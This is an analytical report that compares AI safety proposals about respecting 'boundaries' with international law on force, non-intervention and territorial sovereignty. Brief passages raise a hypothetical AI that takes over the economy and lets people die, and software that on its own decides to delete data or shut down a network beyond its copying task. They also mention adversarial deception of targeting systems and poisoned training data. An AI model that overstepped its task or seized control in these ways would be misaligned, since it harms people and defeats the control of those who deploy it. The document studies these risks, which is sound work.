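# Non-intervention and territorial integrity as precedents for when an AI system may cross a state's boundary

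## Why would a national border be a model for restraint in an AI system?

Since 2022, some AI safety researchers have proposed that AI systems should respect boundaries, meaning the separations between a cell, a person, a household or a country and its surroundings. National borders are one example, and states have long experience of writing, using and abusing rules about them. International law forbids states to use force against one another, with a few exceptions that governments and lawyers have argued over since 1945. This record is a reasonable place to look for what a rule about boundaries can do and where it fails.

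### Boundaries as membranes

The proposal comes mainly from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, describes a boundary as a generalised membrane, a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. His six examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border, which separates a state from its neighbours or from international waters. He chose "living system" because it is broader than "agent": a country whose government is internally divided still has a boundary, even if it hardly acts as one body. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, quotes a later post in which Critch shortened the definition to the "approximate causal separation" of regions in a physical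 or abstract space.

Critch uses "boundary" to mean a membrane that exists regardless of what the system inside it thinks, rather than an arbitrary constraint or a social norm. This is easy to accept for a cell but harder for a national border, much of which consists of agreements and maps. One reader of *«Boundaries», Part 1* objected in the discussion that people have drawn many boundaries arbitrarily and wrongly, so a good theory also needs criteria for when to disregard one.

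Critch first applied the concept to bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies how parties settle on one agreement among many possible ones. The standard solutions, such as the one John Nash proposed in 1950, need a "disagreement point", the payoff each party falls back on if the talks fail. The theory treats this payoff as fixed, but in practice one party can threaten or damage the other's fallback. Something has to protect it, and Critch proposes the boundary. For example, a person can leave a negotiation because they have a house to return to. Critch also describes wars as dealings between states that are almost entirely about a violated or threatened boundary and where the new boundaries will run.

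Much other work on safe AI tries to learn human preferences and build a system that pursues them. Critch wants to treat boundaries "as more fundamental than preferences", a phrase that *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* quotes from another post in his series. His reason, which he gives in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), is that different observers can check whether a boundary has survived. Someone can respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, without a theory of what bacteria want. Similarly, an outsider can tell whether an army has entered a country of forty million people without knowing how to satisfy their many different preferences. Critch also conjectures, in a passage labeled as speculation, that groups of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries, because concepts that many different minds can express are easier to agree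 on.

### Measuring what gets in

The formal version in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* splits the whole state of the world, at each step in time, into four parts:

- V, the interior, which Critch calls the viscera;
- A, the active boundary: the features of the boundary that the interior mainly controls, in other words the system's actions;
- P, the passive boundary: the features that the outside mainly controls, in other words the system's perceptions;
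- E, the environment, meaning everything else.

For a country, V might be the cabinet's deliberations, P the reports from embassies and border posts, and A the orders to ports and troops. In a system with a perfect boundary, outside influence enters only through P, and the interior affects the world only through A. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leak. With a prime mark for the next time step, the inward leak is

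Infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P),

which he combines over all time steps, for instance by taking the average or the maximum. The symbol I stands for conditional mutual information. It counts how many bits of uncertainty about the first item disappear when someone who already knows the items after the bar also learns the middle one. So imagine an observer who knows everything about the country's interior, actions and perceptions today. If news of the outside world would not help this observer predict the interior and the actions of tomorrow, infiltration is zero. The outward leak has the same form:

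Exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E).

For example, a small country might decide each month whether to open its only port. Each month, a neighbour tosses a fair coin to choose whether it wants the port open or shut, then sends its wish through an ambassador, whose message arrives one month late. E is the neighbour's current wish, P is the message that has just arrived, V is the government's plan, and A is the order at the port, which follows the plan one month later. If the government always does what the latest message asks, anyone who knows P can predict the next plan, and also knowing E doesn't improve the prediction, so infiltration is 0 bits.

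Suppose the neighbour plants code in the ministry's computers that makes the next plan match the neighbour's current wish. The message on the table reports last month's wish and gives no clue to this month's. An observer who knows only the message can predict the next plan no better than chance, but one who also knows E can predict it with certainty, so infiltration is 1 bit a month, the most this example allows. If the code works only half the time, and the government otherwise follows the message, an observer who knows the message has about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the next plan. Knowing E as well cuts that to 0.5 bits on average, so infiltration is about 0.31 bits. If a spy in the original, uninfected ministry only copied the plan and sent it home, infiltration would stay at 0 and exfiltration would rise to 1 bit.

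The example also shows two limits of the measure. In the first case the country obeys its neighbour completely, but infiltration is zero because the influence came through the intended channel. An ultimatum backed by tanks would also score zero, although international law has rules against threats and coercion. The result also depends on the probabilities one assumes. If the neighbour always wanted the port shut, E would carry no information, and infiltration would fall to zero even though the code was still running the ministry. The formula detects only one kind of intrusion, so it also needs a separate rule about who may do what.

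Critch supplies part of that rule with the idea of a decision rule, which describes how a system's present interior, actions and perceptions lead to its next interior and actions. A decision rule leaves out the environment, E, so it can describe a system perfectly only when infiltration is zero, meaning that the environment affects the interior and actions only through perceptions. A living system, in his definition, makes decisions that keep the system and its boundary going. He can therefore distinguish an invited opening from a violation. Suppose two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex has not violated Bailey's boundary if Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule running and Bailey opens up as a result of that rule.

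### A short list of prohibitions

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, included the idea in a safety proposal, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, in December 2022. Under the proposal, people and AI tools would build a model of the world that humans can understand, other AI tools would search for plans within that model, and a mathematical checker would test each plan against a written specification before anyone carried it out. A complete specification of human values looks out of reach, but davidad hopes that nobody needs one. His "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis" ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions) holds that there is some set of conditions that people can understand, that a system can feasibly meet, and that would make existential safety very likely if met. Existential safety means, roughly, that humanity survives and keeps its future. The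 conditions would demand more than "don't kill everyone" and far less than the whole of ethics. His optimism rested largely on the work on boundaries by Critch and by Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in the field. An answer posted beneath the proposal cites law as a precedent, because increasingly formal bright lines about what counts as definitely bad seem to have done much to reduce bad things over history.

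Countries have an uncertain place in this plan. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue with Chris Lakin, davidad accepts "to first order" a summary in which the boundaries that matter are mainly those of humans, to some degree those of animals and plants, and maybe those of nations and institutions. He also agrees that boundaries will not cover all of safety and that a specification would need other items, such as clean water and air. His answers to test cases in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* show some of what boundaries leave out. He says that pouring concrete around an occupied house would probably violate the occupant's boundary, because people can normally walk out of their homes. Destroying all of someone's food sources without touching their body almost surely would not, and withholding a cure definitely would not. He calls advertising a weak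 point of the concept. The food case matters for states too, because an outsider can starve a country without entering it.

A March 2024 note on the original proposal describes it as largely outdated by davidad's programme thesis for Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that the agency would stop investing in specialised AI systems and broaden its mathematical toolkit instead, because frontier AI had advanced so quickly. Davidad has since become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening* reports that his thinking has turned towards moral realism. The 2022 hypothesis remains the clearest statement of what boundary rules might achieve, but nobody has shown that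 such a list exists.

One commenter on Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) challenged the prohibition on intrusion with three cases. In the first, a surgeon rightly cuts into a patient. In the second, an AI system takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, then stops maintaining it and lets them die, which is monstrous even though the system has intruded on nobody. The third is killing Hitler in 1940, a grave intrusion that most people would endorse. Lakin replied that the patient's consent settles the first case and that a broken promise to support people would settle the second. For the third, he wondered whether the theory needs a rule to minimise the net number of violations. Such a rule would require an intrusion that prevents ten others, while a strict prohibition would forbid it. Lakin disliked how close the rule came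 to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever has the best total outcome, and he left the question open.

### How the law between states works

States had to decide when one state may cross another's boundary long before AI researchers faced a similar question. The usual test of statehood comes from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a treaty between countries in the Americas, which lists a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. A state has sovereignty, which means supreme authority within its territory and independence from other states. Sovereignty gives it a right to territorial integrity, so other states may not take its territory or enter it by force. In this report, a crossing is any act, by soldiers or by code, that enters or takes effect inside a state without its consent. A crossing may be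 lawful or unlawful. A foreign army that the government has validly invited does not make a crossing, because the state has consented.

States, rather than a world parliament, make international law, and they do so in two main ways. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that have accepted it. The most important one here is the 1945 Charter of the United Nations, which now binds 193 member states. Customary international law is unwritten. It forms when states generally follow a practice in the belief that the law requires or permits it (opinio juris). Both elements are necessary. Heads of state routinely send one another condolences, for example, but this isn't a rule of customary law because nobody thinks the law obliges them to. Custom binds states generally, including those that never signed anything on the subject, and it can shift as states act differently and persuade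 others that the new conduct is lawful. Diplomats had immunity under custom for centuries before states wrote the rules into a treaty in 1961. Some rules, including the ban on force, exist in both treaty and custom.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The Charter allows force in two situations, in self-defence against an armed attack and when the UN Security Council has authorised it. The ban is the default, so a state that sends troops over a border has to show that an exception applies and meet its conditions. A state acting in self-defence, for example, must report to the Security Council immediately. Governments have also claimed exceptions that the Charter doesn't spell out, to strike first, pursue armed groups, stop massacres or rescue their citizens, and most disputes are about these claims. A separate rule forbids coercive interference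 in another state's affairs, even without force.

The rules that protect national borders appeal to people who worry about AI because they govern states, which are powerful, hold very different values and have no common ruler. A theocracy and a liberal democracy can agree not to invade each other without agreeing on how to live. Highly capable AI systems might one day stand in a similar position towards people and one another, especially if rival companies and governments build them. A reader of the dialogue between Lakin and davidad also suggested that developers could build systems to match the boundaries that existing law protects, instead of deriving new ones. The comparison has weaknesses, since historians dispute the familiar story of an old "Westphalian" order of inviolable states, and an AI system differs from a state in ways that may matter.

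International law bans states from intervening in one another's territory but allows exceptions, so anyone using it as a model for an AI system has to decide whether to include the exceptions. A system that followed only the ban would stay out of every country that had not let it in, even during a massacre there. A system that also followed the exceptions would sometimes have grounds to enter, and someone, perhaps the system itself, would have to decide when those grounds existed.

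## What does the ban on force forbid, and does unintended harm count?

For much of modern history, international law let states go to war to pursue their interests. That changed in 1928 with the Kellogg-Briand Pact, whose parties renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". The word "war" was a weak point, because a government could fight without admitting that it was at war. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, it called the fighting an incident. The UN Charter uses the wider word "force" and covers threats as well.

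### The words of Article 2(4)

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits member states from "the threat or use of force" in their international relations. The ban covers force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state" and force that is inconsistent with the UN's purposes in any other way.

The reference to international relations limits the ban to dealings between states, so a government that fights rebels at home doesn't breach it. Relations between the states involved also affect whether anyone regards an act as force. *Elements of Prohibited Force* (Pobjie, 2024) gives the example of 170 Swiss infantry soldiers who got lost in March 2007 and walked into Liechtenstein with their rifles. Liechtenstein made no official protest, but a hostile neighbour would have treated the same march very differently.

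A threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, explained this in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. A state may therefore warn that it will defend itself if another state attacks.

"Force" means armed force, with any kind of weapon. Russell Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, defines it by its effects. Missiles that kill people clearly count, and so does code that makes aircraft crash. A growing number of states would add cyber operations that do no physical damage but have comparable effects. A few, such as Norway, would also count operations that destabilise an economy, but Buchan thinks this makes the definition too broad.

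Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers very small uses of force. Some say it covers all force, because the records of the 1945 San Francisco conference, where states agreed the Charter, describe an "absolute all-inclusive prohibition". Buchan replies that this would trivialise a rule whose breach has serious consequences, and argues that the ban covers only force above a minimum level of seriousness. He also thinks that sending troops over a border is not a use of force if they harm nobody and damage nothing, although it may be an unlawful threat. Part of his evidence is that states don't treat flights by foreign military aircraft as breaches of Article 2(4).

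This last view is hard to accept in cases of occupation. The UN General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression lists military occupation after an invasion, "however temporary", as aggression. It also lists troops who stay in a country after its permission has ended, even if they never fire a shot. Russia took Crimea in 2014 with very little shooting, and a ban on force that did not cover such cases would fail to protect states from losing territory this way.

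### Does a short raid count?

Some lawyers have used the words "territorial integrity or political independence" to narrow the ban. They argue that a state keeps its territorial integrity if nobody takes any of its land, and its independence if its government stays in charge. On their reading, a raid to destroy a weapon or free a hostage would harm neither if the troops then withdrew. If the raid also served a UN purpose, such as protecting human rights, the final words of Article 2(4) wouldn't forbid it either.

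The drafting history is strong evidence against this narrow reading. The great powers' 1944 draft didn't mention territory or independence. Smaller states, Australia prominent among them, had the words added at San Francisco because they wanted a specific assurance. The narrow reading would turn that assurance into a gap in their protection. According to Pobjie, the drafters included the final words to prevent loopholes. The purposes begin with keeping international peace, and the Charter separately requires states to settle disputes peacefully, so a raid is hard to reconcile with those purposes even when its cause is good.

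The argument came before the ICJ in its first case between states, over the Corfu Channel, a strait that runs partly through Albanian waters. According to the ICJ's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), the British navy had swept the channel in 1944, checked it in 1945 and found no mines. In May 1946 an Albanian battery fired at British cruisers there. On 22 October Britain sent two cruisers and two destroyers through, partly to see whether Albania would fire again. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured.

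Britain then announced that it would sweep the channel again. Albania objected to any sweep inside its waters without its consent and proposed a joint commission to decide which area the sweep could cover. British minesweepers went in anyway on 12 and 13 November, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by. They cut 22 mines and sent two to Malta for examination. Britain said that the mines were evidence that Albania, or whoever had laid them, might remove. Its lawyers also argued that the sweep, known as Operation Retail, had not deprived Albania of territory or independence.

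The court held Albania responsible for the explosions and found the October voyage lawful, because warships may pass innocently through an international strait in peacetime. But it held unanimously that Britain's minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty. It called the right of intervention that Britain claimed a "manifestation of a policy of force", and warned that only the most powerful states could use it. It also rejected Britain's defence of self-help. The court treated Albania's failure to carry out its duties after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance, and the only remedy it gave Albania was a declaration that Britain had broken the law.

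Operation Retail was unlawful even though it lasted only two days and took no territory. The judgment is less decisive about Article 2(4), because the two governments had asked only whether Britain violated Albania's sovereignty, and the court answered in those terms. It also found that the British fleet was not there to put political pressure on Albania. A defender of the narrow reading can therefore argue that the sweep was a lesser wrong than a use of force, but that argument would not give a state a legal right to carry it out.

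### Lesser force and armed attacks

The ICJ held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that illegal force doesn't always give the victim a right to fight back. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. It claimed to be defending Nicaragua's neighbours, chiefly El Salvador, where it said Nicaragua was supplying other rebels.

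The court used the "scale and effects" of an operation to separate armed attacks, the gravest uses of force, from less grave ones. Sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack if the same operation by a state's regular troops would have been one, but a mere frontier incident is not. Supplying rebels with weapons may be an unlawful use of force, but the court held that it is not an armed attack. The arms supplies the United States complained of therefore couldn't justify its use of force against Nicaragua.

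Article 2(4) bans all uses of force, or at least all serious ones, but Article 51 allows self-defence only against an armed attack, so a state can suffer unlawful force without gaining the right to use force in self-defence. A victim of lesser force can complain to the Security Council, go to a court that has jurisdiction, or take countermeasures. A countermeasure is an act, such as suspending a trade treaty, that would normally break an obligation to the wrongdoer and is meant to make the wrongdoer stop. The Articles on State Responsibility don't allow forcible countermeasures.

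In *Nicaragua*, the court said that other states may not use force to help a victim that has suffered less than an armed attack. It left open what the victim may do in response. Bruno Simma, one of the court's judges, argued in a separate opinion in 2003 that the victim could use limited, proportionate force to stop the assault. The United States holds that any illegal use of force can trigger self-defence. Requiring an armed attack helps to stop a border shooting from growing into a war, but it also rewards an aggressor that keeps each operation small.

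### What consent changes

Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility provides that valid consent removes the wrongfulness of an act, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. For example, permission for troops to train in one province does not cover fighting in another.

Consent must come from someone who can speak for the state whose territory is involved. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain also relied on permission from Greece, because an international mine-clearing board had allotted the channel to it. The ICJ gave this no weight, partly because nobody had consulted Albania about the allotment. Consent must also be genuine. In December 1979, Soviet troops killed Afghanistan's president, Hafizullah Amin, and installed a new leader, while Moscow maintained that the Afghan government had invited them.

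A state can withdraw its consent without any particular formality, as the ICJ held in 2005 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Uganda. The court found that Congo had withdrawn its consent to Ugandan troops by 8 August 1998 at the latest. Consent is hardest to judge in a civil war, when the government that invites foreign troops may control little of the country or face a rival that claims to be the government. A government can waive only its own state's rights, so it cannot give a foreign army permission to massacre its people.

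### When an AI system does something nobody intended

Article 2(4) doesn't mention intention. The omission seldom mattered when states used ordinary weapons, because a state that fired a missile nearly always meant to. Buchan asks what happens when a state deploys an AI-enabled system that causes forcible effects nobody intended. He assumes the deployment is an act of the state, since attribution is a separate question.

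In his first scenario, State A sends a drone into State B to kill a member of a terrorist group, but faulty facial recognition leads it to kill a civilian. If the drone is working along a border, it might hit someone in State C instead. Cyber operations carry a similar risk, because code spreads easily between networks and may spread before anyone can stop it. In another scenario, someone works out how a system recognises military objects and puts stickers on a civilian building to make the system mistake it for a military installation, and the system attacks it.

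Most writers who have addressed the question think that a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it intended to use force, but they don't all mean the same thing. Buchan distinguishes an intention to hit a specific target, an intention to use force against a specific state, and a general intention to use force. The choice between them changes the result:

| What happens | Intent to hit this target | Intent to use force against this state | General intent to use force |
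|---|---|---|---|
| A strike on State B hits the wrong target there | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| A strike on State B hits State C by mistake | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| A malfunction launches a missile that nobody meant to fire | No breach | No breach | No breach |

Most of the writers prefer the middle version, which requires an intention to use force against the state that suffers it. Buchan rejects all three and argues for objective responsibility, under which a state can breach the ban without being at fault.

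Buchan answers several arguments for requiring intention. The Kellogg-Briand Pact banned aggressive war, which a state wages on purpose, but he points out that Article 2(4) is much wider. Christian Henderson, an international lawyer, has written that "unintentional coercion" is close to a contradiction and that force is a kind of coercive intervention. Buchan replies that the bans on intervention and force have become distinct, and that the ban on force is about violence, which need not coerce anyone. Threats do require intention, but he sees no reason why actual force must too.

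In May 1999, an American aircraft in NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an outdated map, killing several Chinese nationals. China accused the United States of violating its sovereignty but not of breaching Article 2(4), and some writers infer that a mistaken attack on the wrong state isn't a breach. Buchan notes that China called the bombing a transgression of international law "whether deliberate or not" and that Russia and Iraq said it had violated the Charter, but he concedes that none of them cited the ban on force. Angry statements in the Security Council are weak evidence for either side, since governments often condemn an act without choosing their legal grounds carefully.

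He has better evidence in what states have recently published about cyber operations. Australia and New Zealand take account of effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and an effect can be expected without being intended. The African Union also refers to expected effects. According to Buchan, no state's paper makes intention or negligence a condition of a breach. But few governments mention expected effects, and the silence of the rest doesn't show that they reject intention as a requirement. In 2012 the United States listed intent among the factors for deciding whether a cyber operation is a use of force.

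Buchan limits objective responsibility by requiring causation, which he divides into two steps. The first is to show that the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct. This is easy in most of his scenarios, because there would have been no strike if State A had not sent the drone. The test works badly when several states independently attack the same military network and each attack alone would have disabled it. The network would still have failed if any one of the attacks had not happened, so none of them counts as a cause. Buchan mentions an alternative test that some scholars prefer, but finds little sign that international courts have adopted it.

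The second step is to decide whether the link between the conduct and the harm is close enough to hold the state responsible. Some courts require a direct link, which excludes knock-on effects, and others require a "proximate" one, which Buchan finds too vague. He prefers to ask whether a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen the forcible effects in the ordinary course of events. Under his test, a state breaches Article 2(4) if it sends a surveillance drone into a forecast storm and the drone crashes onto a village, but not if the forecast was good and freak weather brought the drone down.

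The same test applies when someone deceives the system. A state is responsible if it deploys a system without testing it enough to be reasonably confident that it can resist deception, or if it redeploys a system that has already been fooled. It is not responsible if the system was thoroughly tested to industry standards and had resisted earlier attempts, because the deception then counts as a new and independent cause. If the deceiver is itself a state, Buchan would hold that state responsible for the strike.

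He insists that this is not a test of negligence, which asks whether a state took reasonable precautions. His example resembles Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and later spread to other computers. A state plants code in an isolated network at a nuclear plant, and a technician accidentally releases it onto the internet, where it damages systems in other countries. The state is responsible even if it took reasonable steps to contain the code, because an escape was foreseeable. The test is closer to negligence in the case of the deceived drone, because good testing is what makes the deception unforeseeable.

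The test is strictest for systems whose behaviour the deploying state can't predict. Buchan imagines a state sending software to copy data from a foreign network, and the software deciding on its own to delete data or shut the network down. If the state lacked reasonable confidence about what the software would do, he would treat nearly all the resulting harm as foreseeable. Marques (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, and adds that a state can't easily call the corruption of a system's training data unforeseeable, because security experts have documented the technique well.

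Marques also reads *Nicaragua* as making intention irrelevant to whether an operation is an armed attack, which goes further than the judgment does. The court said it was hard to decide whether some Nicaraguan incursions into neighbouring countries were armed attacks because it knew little about the possible motives for them. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the court also considered whether a mine had been laid with the specific aim of harming American ships.

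Pobjie thinks that the Charter's protection of state sovereignty supports a requirement of coercive intent, and the lost Swiss soldiers show why states might care about intention in practice. Buchan mainly worries that such a requirement would deny victims the protection of Article 2(4) whenever a machine made the mistake, and that victims would struggle to prove what a government had intended. His rule answers both worries, but if intention is also irrelevant to armed attacks, a serious enough foreseeable malfunction could give the victim a right of self-defence against a government that never meant to attack it. A court could accept Buchan's reading of Article 2(4) and still consider intention under Article 51. The accident would then be unlawful, but it would not necessarily entitle the victim to use force in response.

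## When is interference without force unlawful?

States do many hostile things to one another without violence, such as cutting off trade, paying opposition groups, spreading false stories and breaking into computers. Most of these acts fall outside the ban on force, but customary international law separately bans intervention. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ found that funding the contras was not a use of force but was still an unlawful intervention.

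### A free choice and coercion

The International Court of Justice (1986) described non-intervention as the right of every state to conduct its affairs without outside interference. To be prohibited, an intervention must concern a matter that the state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and it must use coercion, which the court called "the very essence" of the wrong. An ambassador who lobbies a parliament against a new tax interferes in such a matter but does not use coercion, so the lobbying is not a prohibited intervention.

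The court drew on the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970), usually known as the Friendly Relations Declaration. Under it, no state has the right to intervene in another's internal or external affairs, "directly or indirectly, for any reason whatever". States may not use "economic, political or any other type of measures" to coerce another state into subordinating its sovereign rights. Nor may they "organize, assist, foment, finance, incite or tolerate" armed activities meant to violently overthrow another state's government. The declaration does not affect the UN Charter's provisions on keeping international peace, so the Security Council keeps its powers.

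A General Assembly declaration doesn't bind states by itself, but the court treated this one as evidence of opinio juris. When the United States voted for a similar text in 1965, it called the text "only a statement of political intention", but the court noted that the United States made no such reservation in 1970. The court also looked at how states defended their own interventions. American officials had sometimes cited another government's ideology or level of armaments, but as political reasons, without claiming a legal right. The court concluded that states have no general right to support an opposition movement abroad, however worthy its cause appears.

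The UN Charter doesn't spell out a duty for states not to intervene in each other's affairs. Article 2(7), which people often cite, says only that nothing in the Charter authorises the United Nations to intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Charter gave the new organisation broad economic and social tasks, and governments wanted an assurance that it would not use them to run their countries. The duty between states comes from customary international law. In 1966 Britain traced it to the ban on force and the equality of sovereign states. Braverman, then the British attorney general, repeated that view in 2022 in *International Law in Future Frontiers*.

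### What a state may decide freely

Lawyers call the matters that a state may decide freely its reserved domain, or *domaine réservé*. International law limits this domain, so a state may choose its allies but may not commit genocide, and each treaty it joins removes some of its options. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its partners cut Qatar's trade and air links and presented 13 demands. Qatar was free to decide whether to close the television network Al Jazeera or reduce its ties with Iran. Its neighbours also accused it of supporting terrorist groups, but international law prohibits such support, so a demand to stop would have fallen outside its reserved domain.

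The limits of the reserved domain matter because the Friendly Relations Declaration prohibits intervention for any reason, yet most governments think some coercion is justified, such as sanctions against Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. Some lawyers argue that these sanctions cannot be intervention, however much harm they do, because Russia has no right to invade. By the same reasoning, a foreign agency that blocked the accounts an army was using to incite genocide would not be intervening, though it might break another rule. But the state applying the pressure decides for itself whether the target has broken the law. If it is wrong, it has intervened unlawfully, and often no court has jurisdiction to rule on the matter.

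### Two accounts of coercion

Neither treaties nor custom defines coercion, according to Denmark's position in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of governments' cyber policies. Lawyers have traditionally understood it as pressure that compels a choice. One state makes a demand, threatens harm if the other refuses, and may then carry out the threat. For example, before its full-scale invasion in 2022, Russia massed troops near Ukraine and demanded that it give up joining NATO, so Ukraine could refuse only by risking war.

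Pressure can count as coercion even if it fails. If coercion required success, a state would lose its legal protection by holding out, as Cuba has against the American embargo for more than sixty years.

Coercion can also mean removing a state's control over a matter. A foreign government that funds rebels weakens the state's control of its territory even if it demands nothing. Braverman adopted this broader account for Britain. She agreed that forcing a state to do something is coercion, but argued that depriving it of its "freedom of control" is enough, even if nobody can identify a specific act it had to perform or abandon. Canada's 2022 position covers effects that deprive, compel or impose an outcome, according to *Prohibition of intervention*, a page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE.

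The choice of account affects what each state must know or intend. A threat works only if the target knows about it, and the state making it means to change a decision. But a state can lose control without noticing, and another state can cause the loss by accident. Suppose code aimed at a country's military network spreads to its election commission and disrupts a vote. Germany and New Zealand require an intention to intervene, so they would not call this intervention. Others think the effect should be enough. But if intention were irrelevant, pollution drifting over a border could count as intervention, because it forces the neighbouring government to respond. The case for requiring intention is therefore stronger for interference without force than for the use of force, which Buchan discusses, because a victim of force has at least suffered violence.

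Some lawyers who have studied the negotiations in the Americas and at the UN conclude that states never meant coercion to define intervention. But governments that have recently published positions on cyber operations still treat it as a requirement.

### Sanctions, propaganda and rigged elections

Economic pressure can easily fit the compelled-choice account. A state that imposes an embargo and promises to lift it once the target changes its policy has made a demand and inflicted harm. Yet in *Nicaragua* the ICJ held, without giving reasons, that the United States did not breach the ban on intervention when it cut aid, reduced Nicaragua's sugar quota and imposed a trade embargo. Western governments have generally opposed treating sanctions as intervention, although a 2023 EU regulation allows the Union to respond when another country uses trade measures to force a policy on it or its members.

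One solution is to consider how severely the particular target is harmed. Ending aid might ruin a poor country that depends on it and hardly affect a rich one. But severity alone doesn't separate coercion from hard bargaining. Greece, for example, blocked its northern neighbour from joining NATO for years, until the country agreed to rename itself North Macedonia.

The lost-control account is hard to apply to economic measures that come without a demand. American export controls on advanced chips limit what China can build, and China is entitled to decide its own industrial policy. But a state that refuses to sell its own goods has not taken control of anything in the other country. If refusing to trade were enough to count as unlawful intervention, a state would need a justification each time it stopped selling something important.

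Open propaganda isn't coercion on either account, because people can ignore it. Braverman accepts that states may express critical views about other countries' elections. Covert disinformation is harder to classify. False notices with the wrong polling day could stop thousands of people from voting, which would take some control of the election away from the state. Invented scandals leave people able to vote as they like, and nobody can reliably measure how many votes they change. The Lieber Institute's *Rethinking Coercion in Cyberspace* criticises the coercion test as increasingly outdated for such operations. Without that test, lawyers would need another way to distinguish prohibited intervention from ordinary interference, such as a foreign broadcaster's criticism of a candidate.

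Election tampering is the best argument for the lost-control account. A foreign agency that secretly changes the vote count takes the choice of government away from the voters without making a demand or pressuring anyone's decision. Lawfare's *A Frontier Without Direction* lists manipulating an electoral system among the examples of intervention that Jeremy Wright, Braverman's predecessor, gave in 2018, and other governments broadly agree that at least some election tampering is intervention. If coercion meant only compelling a choice, undetected election fraud would not be unlawful, even though a clumsy threat to a government could be.

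Now suppose the foreign agency secretly alters the figures that a finance ministry uses, and the ministers raise taxes as a result. The agency hasn't compelled their choice, because it hasn't threatened them. It is less clear whether they have lost control of the decision. They would have lost it if the agency's code had changed the tax rate itself. With false figures they still make the decision, much as they would after believing an ambassador's lie, and states don't treat every diplomatic lie as intervention. The closer an operation comes to making the decision for the government, the stronger the case that it is coercive.

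### Is entry alone enough?

A state can violate another's territorial sovereignty without coercing it. Foreign police violate it when they cross a border to arrest a suspect, as did the British minesweepers in the Corfu Channel. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice treated respect for territorial sovereignty as a duty separate from non-intervention, and one that covers a state's coastal waters and airspace. Governments disagree about how this duty applies when an intruder enters a foreign computer network remotely.

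Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, divides their positions into three camps:

- **Any unauthorised access.** France and the African Union, which has 55 member states, hold that entering another state's networks without permission violates its sovereignty, whatever happens next. Austria took a similar approach in 2024 and applied it to industrial cyber espionage.
- **Harmful effects.** The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a handbook that international experts wrote on the law of cyber operations, requires physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with an inherently governmental function. Most Western governments and Japan take this approach.
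- **No separate rule.** The United Kingdom doesn't accept that international law has a specific sovereignty rule for cyber operations, so it relies on the ban on intervention.

The United States hasn't committed itself on whether sovereignty is a rule of its own. Its 2021 position, as Kurosaki describes it, is that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances".

Kurosaki explains these positions by what each government stands to gain. A strict rule protects a state's networks but limits its own operations abroad. African governments have mostly been targets, so they want protection, while Britain wants to keep GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, free to operate abroad. Braverman defended Britain's position on legal grounds, arguing that a prohibition must be clearly established and that the general concept of sovereignty is too vague to supply one. Britain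 also has a reason to define coercion broadly, because it recognizes no sovereignty rule that would prohibit operations that fall short of coercion.

Kurosaki believes that customary law is moving towards the ban on any unauthorised access. The number of governments endorsing the ban supports his view, but their conduct is weaker evidence. According to Lawfare, critics have accused France of carrying out the same kinds of operation that it considers unlawful. Kurosaki replies that a rule can survive a breach if the state denies what it did, as China did when it was accused of stealing personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. His reply doesn't apply to Britain, which openly disputes that the rule exists. Open disagreement from states with major cyber capabilities makes it harder to show that a general custom has formed.

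### A silent copy of a model's weights

Suppose State A's intelligence service sends an AI agent into the network of a government laboratory in State B. The agent copies the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers set during training that are needed to run it. It then leaves without damaging anything, and the laboratory keeps working normally. Assume the agent's acts count as acts of State A.

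A similar operation has already taken place. Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) recounts a November 2025 report by Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. Attackers whom Anthropic believed to be a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool against targets including government agencies, and extracted private data with little human supervision. Some lawyers and technical experts at the workshop the article describes thought that AI changes cyber operations in degree but not in kind. On that view, the same legal tests apply to State A's agent as to a human hacker.

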